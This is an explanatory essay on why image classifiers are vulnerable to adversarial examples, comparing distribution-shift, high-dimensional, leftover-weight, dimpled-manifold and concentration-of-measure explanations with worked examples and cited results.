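# Why Adversarial Examples Exist: Distribution Shift, High-Dimensional Inputs and the Rival Explanations

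## What is an adversarial example, and what must an explanation account for?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can label 95% of ordinary pictures correctly and still fail on nearly all of them once an attacker adjusts the pixels by amounts a person would not notice. Researchers have known this since 2013 but still disagree about the cause.

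The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a neural network for labelling photographs, classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. The network labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though it looks unchanged to a human eye. It labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. After the network's rescaling of the pixels, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

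*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by rewording the e-mails. Those early attackers might change every character of a message. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that an attacker needs to change surprisingly little.

### Measuring the change and the damage

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one of k labels, where n is the input dimension. A 32 by 32 colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. For a 400 by 400 picture, n = 480,000. Each picture is a point in n-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and a decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. A successful attack moves a point across a decision boundary.

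How far the point has travelled depends on the ruler. Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes to the n values. Most studies measure it with one of two norms:

l2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

l-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|)

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any single value, so an attacker who stays within an l-infinity limit may still alter every pixel. The perturbation size, epsilon (ε), is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

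A change that is tiny in every coordinate can still have a fairly large l2 length, because the largest l2 length possible under a fixed l-infinity limit grows with the square root of n, the number of coordinates. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, the usual l-infinity limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range of a pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an l2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or roughly 1.74, which is more than three times the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

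Now let c(x) be the true label of x, and let x be a random draw from the distribution of natural inputs. Then:

test error = Pr( f(x) ≠ c(x) )

robust error = Pr( some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ c(x) )

Researchers estimate both on images they held back from training. When ε = 0, the two are equal. Robust accuracy is 1 minus robust error.

Nobody can try every x′, so researchers run attacks and count the successes. They usually use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard. This count gives only a lower limit on robust error, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, and the true error can be much higher. One defended network on the leaderboard kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% under a more persistent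 attack.

### Wrong compared with what?

The formula for robust error compares the output on the altered picture with the true label of the original picture. Other comparisons are possible, and authors do not always announce which one they are making. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The output has changed, whether or not it was right to begin with.
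- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output is wrong for the new input.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the true label of the original input.

According to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition, as did much of the work that followed. Benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition because the error-region definition needs the true label of x′, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that altered inputs usually come without labels.

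The three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original input correctly, so f(x) = c(x), and the alteration leaves the true label unchanged, so c(x′) = c(x). Both conditions hold for the panda. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both nearly hold in practice, since the classifiers under study are accurate and small changes rarely turn one object into another.

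In theoretical work, the two definitions can disagree badly. Diochnos and colleagues studied classifiers that read a string of random bits and output 1 only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 3 bits, and the learned classifier lists those 3 and 97 more. By the prediction-change definition the classifier looks very robust, because their formulas give an average of 50 bit-flips to change its prediction. By the error-region definition it is fragile, because an average of at most 4 flips is enough to cause an error. The attacker only has to set the 3 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true label 1 while the classifier still outputs 0.

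The definitions disagree in the opposite direction about a perfect classifier. If f and c are the same function, no input satisfies f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the error-region definition allows no adversarial examples. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adopts this reading and treats any adversarial perturbation as a sign of an imperfect labeller. Under the other two definitions, even a perfect classifier can have many adversarial examples, wherever a true class boundary passes close to the data. Anyone who claims that adversarial examples are unavoidable therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

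The term is also used more loosely. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined it while helping with the 2013 paper, noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field had no agreed definition. He preferred to include any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small. That definition suits security work, where an attacker has no reason to be subtle. But an explanation of why adversarial examples exist must account for mistakes caused by small changes, since it isn't puzzling that a heavily repainted picture gets the wrong label.

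### Shift and the data manifold

Ordinary machine learning relies on the assumption that training data and later inputs come from the same probability distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of later inputs. For example, if every test photograph is darker than the training photographs, the inputs have shifted even though the correct labels are unchanged, and accuracy may drop. An input is in-distribution if it has appreciable probability under the training distribution.

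An attacker computes x′ instead of drawing it from that distribution, so x′ might never occur naturally. Serban and colleagues report that some researchers have therefore classed adversarial examples as a case of distribution shift. They object that the common remedies for shift do not help against adversarial examples. This is some evidence against the classification, but it is not conclusive, since a remedy that works for changes in lighting, for example, may not work for another kind of shift.

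The second idea is the data manifold. Setting a picture's 3,072 values at random almost always produces static, so researchers commonly assume that natural pictures lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pictures. Moving along this surface changes a picture in natural ways, such as tilting a handwritten 7, while moving off it leads to inputs that no camera or pen produces. When n is large, a great many independent directions may lead off the surface.

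### The facts to be explained

An explanation of adversarial examples must account for the pattern of errors near correctly classified inputs. The existence of such errors would not be very interesting by itself, because every classifier makes some mistakes.

An explanation must first account for how small the changes are. Changing one bit per pixel was enough for the panda. What counts as small depends on the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of its range. They justified this by arguing that each pixel encodes little more than ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits.

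Most inputs are also vulnerable. The undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench labels 94.78% of test pictures correctly, but its accuracy on the same pictures falls to 0.0% under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255. Any explanation of adversarial examples must account for both results.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. If each pixel moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the label usually survives noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation that would change it. Training on random noise also gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise added, and these misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

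Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture or different training examples. The cause therefore cannot be an accident of a single training run.

An explanation must also account for the mixed record of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs with perturbations chosen during training to raise its error. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error on digits perturbed by a simple one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Results are worse with stronger attacks and harder images. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, and it reaches 73.71% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top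 entry reaches 42.66%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for changes to the pictures limited in the l-infinity norm. The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures is measured only where Bunzel had a figure for an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture.

| Pictures | Perturbation size | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean cost in ordinary accuracy |
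|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

These averages mix old models with new ones, so they understate what the best methods achieve. Still, an explanation should account for why adversarial training works as well as it does and why it doesn't work better.

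Finally, people are mostly unaffected, although some researchers have built images meant to mislead human viewers who get only a brief look. Diochnos and colleagues describe those images as confusing enough that "I do not know" would be a plausible answer, which is a much milder failure than calling a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The human case at least suggests that the weakness is not inherent in the task.

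### Pockets, and what came after

When they reported their discovery, Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial inputs sit in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. Such inputs would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so thickly scattered that one lies close to nearly every ordinary picture. The researchers compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although every interval contains some.

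The conjecture reconciles a low test error with a high robust error. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), a record of an early discussion, grants that mistakes on a countable dense set would leave the ordinary error rate unchanged, but adds, "good luck proving that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs". The larger problem is that the conjecture redescribes the facts without explaining why training would leave pockets at all, or why two networks trained on different pictures would have them in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues also found adversarial examples with a single step in an easily computed direction, which would be unlikely if the pockets were small and isolated.

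Researchers later proposed several reasons. One is that attacked inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, and a continuous space with thousands of dimensions offers so many directions that a tiny shift is enough to cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to the distribution-shift part of this explanation when they compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as fake at points that are improbable under the data distribution. A geometric explanation doesn't require a shift. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability, including the set of errors. The linear explanation is that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of small changes add up to a large one. Other researchers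 blame a shortage of capacity or data, and argue that robust classifiers exist but require a more complex function, or more examples, than ordinary training provides. The non-robust-features explanation is that the perturbations alter patterns that do predict the label in the training data but that people don't use.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and they differ in the kind of cause they propose. A cause may be necessary, so that removing it makes adversarial examples disappear; sufficient, so that it produces them on its own; or only contributory, so that more of it makes them easier to find. Authors switch between these claims. Goodfellow and colleagues write that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples, and also that it is their primary cause in neural networks. A simple linear model can demonstrate the first claim but not the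 second. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are more cautious. They found that attacks need smaller changes as image resolution rises, which makes dimension at least a contributor, but they leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry together with the data or from the design of the networks.

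## How could a distribution shift and a high-dimensional input together cause adversarial examples?

One explanation of adversarial examples combines a distribution shift with a high-dimensional input. This joint argument has four premises:

1. Low test error constrains a model only on the training distribution.
2. Attacked inputs come from another distribution, however similar they look.
3. A continuous input with many dimensions offers many directions that the training data never constrain, and small changes along them add up.
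4. The trained model's output varies along those directions.

Nobody seems to have written a standard version of this argument, and most of its parts come from different people. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, credit the shift explanation to Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, who frame robustness as the problem of training on one distribution and testing on another in *Adversarial Examples are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Goodfellow and colleagues explained how small changes add up. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasized the number of directions leading away from the data. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) comes closest to combining these ideas. It observes that the training distribution lies on a manifold of much lower dimension than the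 input space, so attackers can leave it in many directions.

### What a low test error leaves open

Test error misses any mistakes in a region of probability zero, just as it would miss the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues conjectured.

If natural pictures lie exactly on a manifold, almost the whole input space is a region of this kind. The manifold is like a sheet of paper with no thickness inside a box. A classifier could be right at every point on the sheet and wrong at nearly every point just above it. If an attacker lifts every picture off the sheet by 0.001, the old and new distributions no longer overlap, and anyone who could measure height above the sheet could always tell them apart. But each picture has moved only 0.001, so attacked pictures can come from a different distribution and still look ordinary.

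The link between robust error and distribution shift can also be made exact. Let P be the distribution of pictures together with their true labels. Call another distribution Q reachable if someone can turn P into Q by moving each picture a distance of at most ε while keeping its label. Then:

robust error of f at size ε = the largest error of f on any reachable Q

Each picture in a reachable Q is some x moved by at most ε. If f mislabels the moved picture, x has an adversarial example within ε, so the error on Q can't exceed the robust error. Moving each x that has an adversarial example onto one of them, and leaving the others where they are, gives a Q whose error equals the robust error.

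This suggests why the usual remedies for distribution shift fail against adversarial examples. They typically prepare a model for a shift fixed in advance, whereas an attacker chooses the worst Q after seeing the model.

But the equation holds for every classifier, including robust ones, and every data set, so it can't explain why robust error is high. It doesn't establish that attacked inputs are unnatural either, because a reachable Q may consist of natural pictures that have swapped places with their neighbours. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reports that Gilmer and colleagues' experiments led them to reject the assumption that attacked inputs come from outside the data distribution. Madan and colleagues found errors inside the training distribution by slightly moving the camera in computer-generated scenes. The joint argument can explain only attacks that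 move inputs outside the data distribution.

### A linear classifier with unused inputs

A small example shows how the premises fit together. Take a linear classifier that reads n = 3,072 values and computes a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

The classifier outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose that each of 20 coordinates is close to +1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and that the remaining 3,052 are 0 in every training and test input.

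Gradient descent trains the classifier by repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. The adjustment to weight wᵢ is proportional to xᵢ, the value it multiplies, so if xᵢ is 0 in every training example, the weight keeps its initial value. Initial weights are usually small random values, and in this example their standard deviation is 0.02.

Suppose training gives each of the 20 data coordinates a weight of 0.05. The score is then about 20 × 0.05 = 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the test error is 0. The 3,052 unused weights still have their random values, and their l2 norm is about 0.02 × √3,052, or 1.1.

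An attacker can lower a score of 1 to 0 without changing the data coordinates, by moving the unused coordinates in the direction opposite to their weights. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by 1.1, so a change of length 1/1.1, or about 0.9, brings the score to 0, and any longer change flips the label. An attacker who could alter only the 20 data coordinates would need a change of length 1/(0.05 × √20), or about 4.5, which is half the distance between the two classes. The off-data attack is also hard to see, because it changes each unused coordinate by only about 0.02, while the data values are around 1 in size. A random off-data change of length 0.9 would typically move the score by only 0.018, because most of its effects cancel.

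The table shows the same calculation for different numbers of coordinates and different starting weights. In every row the data occupy the same 20 coordinates and the margin is 1.

| Input dimension | Standard deviation of starting weights | Norm of unused weights | Off-data change (l2) that erases the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.02 | about 0.02 | about 50 |
| 3,072 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 12,288 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
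| 3,072 | unused weights set to 0 | 0 | none is large enough |
| 3,072 | 1/√3,072 = 0.018 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12,288 | 1/√12,288 = 0.009 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first row has a distribution shift without high dimension. The extra coordinate never varied in the training data, and the classifier's output depends on it, but an attacker must change it by 50 to cause an error. So a shift alone can explain why the classifier may be wrong away from the data, but not why a tiny step away is enough.

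In the row with zeroed weights, the input is high-dimensional but the weakness is absent. The data, the number of coordinates and the attacker's options are the same as in the row for 3,072 above it, but none of the 3,052 directions that leave the data changes the score. High dimension also doesn't explain why training fails to remove a weakness, because gradient descent would have adjusted every weight if the training inputs had varied along all 3,072 coordinates. Adversarial training supplies some of that missing variation. When an attacker may move each input by ε, the worst-case score for a positive-class input is its ordinary score minus ε times the norm of all the weights. The unused weights now affect the training error, so gradient descent shrinks them.

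The last two rows complicate the claim that more dimensions make attacks easier. Common initialization schemes use smaller weights when the input has more coordinates. With a standard deviation of 1/√n, the norm of the unused weights stays near 1, so the l2 distance hardly changes between 3,072 and 12,288 coordinates. In the l-infinity norm, however, the change needed per coordinate falls from about 0.023 to about 0.011. The l2 distance also shrinks relative to the norm of the input if that norm grows with n, as it does for photographs.

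Small effects accumulate in a similar way in real networks. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports experiments in which the attacker could change the input only within a randomly chosen part of the input space. Attack success depended essentially on one quantity, ε × (share of the dimensions open to the attacker)^(1/q), where ε is the perturbation size and q is 2 for the l2 norm and 1 for the l-infinity norm. An attacker with a quarter of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation twice as large in l2, and four times as large in l-infinity, as an attacker with all of them. The same formula follows from a linear classifier, and it closely fit the results for every image classifier tested.

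### The premise about the learner

Even if the data do not constrain the model in these directions, its output doesn't necessarily vary along them. With the zeroed weights, for example, the output stays constant.

Some learning methods automatically ignore changes at right angles to the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores the training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Suppose an attacker moves an input x by an amount z at right angles to the data. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to every training example grows by the same amount, ‖z‖². The same example is still the closest, so the label can't change, however large z is and however many dimensions the input has. Whether adversarial examples appear away from the data therefore depends on how a learning method labels inputs where it has no training data, which neither the shift nor the dimension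 determines.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this contrast with two circles, one inside the other, in spaces of increasing dimension. The circles had radii of 1 and 3, and each supplied 1,000 training points. The circles stayed the same as the codimension grew, so the data never used the added dimensions. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack, but a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly at every codimension.

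That comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours, because the attacker had targeted the networks. On MNIST, where the data are less tidy, an attack designed for nearest neighbours did make them misclassify digits, though the altered digits began to look like the new class. But for the synthetic data, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct everywhere within ε of the data manifold if the training points cover the manifold densely enough, and that the density it needs doesn't depend on the input dimension.

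They also measured the direction of the attacks on the circles, and in each case nearly all the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data. A useful baseline is how often a random direction would fall within the same 10 degrees, which follows from the geometry alone.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
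|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | almost 100% |

At codimensions of 1 and 10, the attacks clearly favour directions perpendicular to the data, though for flat circles these include the direction straight towards the other class. At 100 and above, off-data directions so outnumber the others that almost any direction is perpendicular to the data, so the measurement shows little about the network.

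High codimension may also limit adversarial training. A robust classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the data manifold, but adversarial training checks only balls of radius ε around the training points. These balls can cover the manifold and still miss nearly all of the tube. For a grid of points on a flat two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound on the share of the tube covered is π/d, or about 3% when d = 100 and 0.6% when d = 500. The bound would matter most for a model that behaves arbitrarily between the balls, and real networks usually generalise better than that. But when they trained networks adversarially on two parallel planes, they still found adversarial examples within the radius used in training, and these got closer to the data as the codimension grew. Raising the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 made the networks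 more robust but not fully robust, while a nearest-neighbour classifier was perfect with 450.

### Leftover weights in a two-layer network

The linear example assumes a very simple model, but *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that the same thing happens in a small neural network. The network has m hidden neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of the d input values and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network adds up the neurons' outputs with fixed weights of +1/√m or −1/√m, and the sign of the total is the label. The data lie in a linear subspace of codimension ℓ, which can have any orientation.

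Training never touches the part of a neuron's weights that points out of the subspace, for the same reason as before: the data have no component there. With standard starting weights, whose standard deviation is 1/√d, Melamed and colleagues proved that the slope of the output in the off-data directions very probably lies in this range:

√(kℓ / 2md) ≤ off-data slope ≤ √(2kℓ / md)

Here k is the number of active neurons, meaning those whose weighted sum isn't negative. If half the neurons are active and the data occupy 20 of 3,072 dimensions, the slope is between 0.5 and 1. An output of 1 would then fall to zero within a distance of 1 to 2 if the network stayed linear that far. This distance is close to the result for the linear classifier.

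A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a change of label, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a specific perturbation. They added up the off-data weights of all the neurons that push the output towards the wrong label and subtracted those of all the neurons that push it towards the right one. Moving this way raises the first group's weighted sums and does not raise the second group's. The direction depends only on which label the attacker wants to remove, so a single pattern works on every input with that label. The length it needs is at most

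8√2 × output × (m / k′) × √(d / ℓ)

where k′ counts the active neurons that favour the wrong label.

The constants make this theorem weak for images of ordinary size. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which at 3,072 dimensions allows at most 8 hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof method. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 45 for an output of 1, while a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most about 55. The theorem matters more for how these quantities grow with d. If the codimension remains a fixed share of d, the bound for a given output stays the same as d increases, while the length of a typical input grows with √d.

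Their experiments give more direct evidence about the learner, because they changed the leftover weights and kept the data fixed. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits compressed to 32 dimensions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, attacks that left the data subspace had to change the input more to cause a misclassification. Attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also helps in theory, because it shrinks the leftover weights a little at every training step.

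There are good reasons to doubt that leftover weights explain adversarial examples in full-sized networks. Natural pictures don't lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions capture 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10, so the data vary slightly in the other 2,856 directions, and gradient descent does adjust the weights there. Image classifiers are also routinely trained with L2 regularisation and remain vulnerable. The strongest reason is that leftover weights don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In the linear example, an attack on one classifier would move the score of a second, with different random starting weights, by only about 0.018, as random noise would.

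### Dimples

Training might also create the off-data slope instead of merely failing to remove it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) suggest how in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. If cats and dogs are scattered over the sheet of natural pictures inside the box, they propose that the decision boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the dogs, rather than crossing the sheet like a wall between them, as one might expect.

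Shamir and colleagues argue that training finds this shape because it is easier to make. A wall has to wind between many scattered clusters of pictures, and making room for one cluster may leave less room for another. A nearly flat boundary needs only a shallow dimple at each cluster, if the network's output changes steeply from one side of the sheet to the other. That steep change also means that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. If they are right, two networks trained on the same kind of pictures should develop similar boundaries near the sheet. This might explain transfer, though Shamir and colleagues leave that question open.

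To test the model, they approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and then reconstructs them. They divided the full length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of the part lying along the sheet, so a high ratio means that the perturbation points mostly off the sheet. They also ran some attacks that had to stay on the sheet and others that had to leave it at right angles.

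| Data set | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Distance needed on the sheet (l2) | Distance needed off the sheet (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 1.87 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 0.849 | 0.152 |

Off-sheet attacks need clearly smaller changes to the image. An on-sheet attack added a loop to the top of a handwritten 7, so that a person would read it as a 9, while the off-sheet attack surrounded the digit with cloudy noise.

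But the figures are weaker evidence for dimples than they appear. A network that was equally sensitive in every direction would also yield mostly off-sheet perturbations, because most directions lead off the sheet. Its ratio would be about the same as a random direction's, and only the CIFAR-10 ratio is higher. The results fit a network with many off-sheet directions to exploit, but they don't show that training makes those directions especially steep.

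Shamir and colleagues got better evidence from artificial data, because they knew the exact shape of the sheet. On two curved sheets the ratios were 33 and 18, compared with 4.9 for a random direction. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the boundary moved closer to the training pictures early in training and then stayed at about the same distance. This is what one would expect if the boundary first settles against the sheet and then forms dimples.

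On a flat sheet the ratio was 1.0001, which means that the off-sheet part of the attack was about 1.4% as long as the part along the sheet. Shamir and colleagues expected the attack to stay close to the sheet, since two classes that a flat wall can separate need no dimples. The result seems to conflict with the later theorem about leftover weights, which applies to flat data and implies a substantial slope off the sheet. The two are compatible if the slope along the sheet was far steeper. Long training could produce that difference by enlarging the trained weights, and so could small starting weights. In either case the leftover weights would have contributed little to the attack.

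### How much of the input space a network claims

A more recent account is based on the set of all inputs that a network confidently places in a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted each picture until an undefended CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They estimated that the resulting pictures spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of a single class spread across only 10 to 20, depending on the method of estimation. They conclude that the set of inputs the network confidently classifies as cats fills so much of the space that every picture of a dog lies close to it.

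They tested this on 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust and that their classes lay further from other pictures. We would expect this pattern if networks are vulnerable because they give confident answers far from the data. But this is a correlation, and some other effect of how the networks were trained could explain both the dimension and the robustness.

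The comparison with people is less convincing. People still recognize a cat under faint static, whichever pixels the static affects, so the pictures they would call cats also extend in all 3,072 directions. Natural pictures of cats are a much smaller set. The noise from which the search began may also have affected the measurements. When Salvatore and colleagues ran a similar search with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, a caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as a meaningful one.

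Their mathematical illustration also falls short of the real effect. In 3,072 dimensions, they calculated that the squared distance from a random point to a randomly placed ellipsoid falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, which is a distance of about 7. That is still roughly four times 1.74, the largest distance that the usual l-infinity limit allows on CIFAR-10. High dimension brings the class closer in this model, but something about the trained network must account for the remaining gap.

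### Why are people mostly unaffected?

Human vision is a possible counterexample. The eye takes in far more than 3,072 values, and people see only a small fraction of the images that could reach the retina. If high-dimensional, unfamiliar inputs were enough to cause adversarial examples, people should misread pictures as badly as networks do.

The objection defeats any version of the argument that leaves out the learner, but it doesn't refute the full argument, because human perception may vary very little in the directions that ordinary experience leaves unconstrained. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the visual system in effect projects images onto the manifold of natural images, matching a slightly odd eye or ear to a familiar one and discarding pixel-level fluctuations. That would remove an off-manifold perturbation before it could affect recognition. They offer no measurements of human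 vision, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet define the manifold precisely enough to build the same protection into a network.

Adversarial perturbations can also affect people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues used them to sway viewers who saw the images only briefly, and in 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported that subtle perturbations could bias people's choices even without a tight time limit. These effects are much weaker than the near-total failure of an undefended network, but they are hard to reconcile with a visual system that discards every off-manifold change. Either some of the perturbation survives the projection, or part of it was already along the manifold.

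People also haven't faced the same test as networks. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate the most damaging change to each pixel. Nobody can do that for a human brain, so researchers have had to design perturbations against networks and test whether they also fool people. A network would also look more robust if attackers could only use perturbations designed against other networks.

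## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable without any shift?

The geometric explanation, unlike the joint argument, concerns mistakes on inputs from the data distribution. Because of concentration of measure, almost every input may lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if it misclassifies only 1% of the data. An attacker could then reach a mistake from almost any input while staying within the data distribution, whatever the network and however it was trained.

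### A thin band around the equator

The standard example of concentration of measure is a sphere in n dimensions, made up of all the points at distance 1 from the origin, so that x₁² + … + xₙ² = 1. If x₁ is the height of a point, the poles have heights of 1 and −1, and the equator has a height of 0. The n squares add up to 1 and all have the same average, so x₁² averages 1/n. A random point is therefore typically about 1/√n above or below the equator, which is very close when n is large.

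| Dimension | Band of heights that holds 99% of the sphere |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.99 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.73 to 0.73 |
| 100 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| 500 | −0.115 to 0.115 |
| 3,072 | −0.046 to 0.046 |

On an ordinary globe, a band around the equator has to run almost from pole to pole to cover nearly all of the surface, but in 3,072 dimensions a thin strip is enough. Any point can serve as the north pole, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to any equator one draws.

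In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin use the band around the equator of a high-dimensional sphere to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. Suppose the northern hemisphere is one class and the southern hemisphere the other. Almost every point lies close to the equator, so a tiny step can move it into the other class, where any accurate classifier has to change its output. That step also changes the true label, whereas the altered panda is still a panda. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to show that inputs the classifier gets wrong lie close to the data, not just that true class boundaries do.

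Suppose instead that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and that all its mistakes are in a cap around the north pole. In n dimensions, the height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the cap begins at a height of about 2.33/√n, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions. A typical point has a height near 0, so it is only about 0.10 from a mistake, while two random points are usually about 1.4 apart.

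The attacker must move toward the cap. A step in a random direction typically changes the height by only 1/√n of the step's length, or about 1/22 in 500 dimensions. This would explain why random noise does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

### Errors on the spheres themselves

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on another 20 million. It made no mistakes on the test points, so they estimated its error rate to be below 1 in 10 million.

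They then attacked the network by moving the input in small steps that raised the network's error, rescaling the point to its original radius after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. The altered points therefore kept their true label and were as probable as any other point on the sphere. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

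So adversarial examples can exist even when each attacked input, taken alone, is one that the data distribution could produce. A weaker kind of shift remains, because the attacked inputs all fall in a region that a random draw from that distribution would hit less than once in 10 million draws.

The distance of 0.18 is less striking next to the gap between the spheres, which is only 0.3. A perfect classifier with its boundary halfway between them would change its output after a step of 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere. But the dimension clearly mattered. The same training procedure gave an average distance of about 0.7 in 100 dimensions, and in lower dimensions the attack found no errors, although some may have existed.

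Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this task. By a classical result called the isoperimetric inequality, a cap is the arrangement of errors that keeps them furthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. The distance to a cap therefore limits the distance to any set of errors of the same size:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about z/√n

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate.

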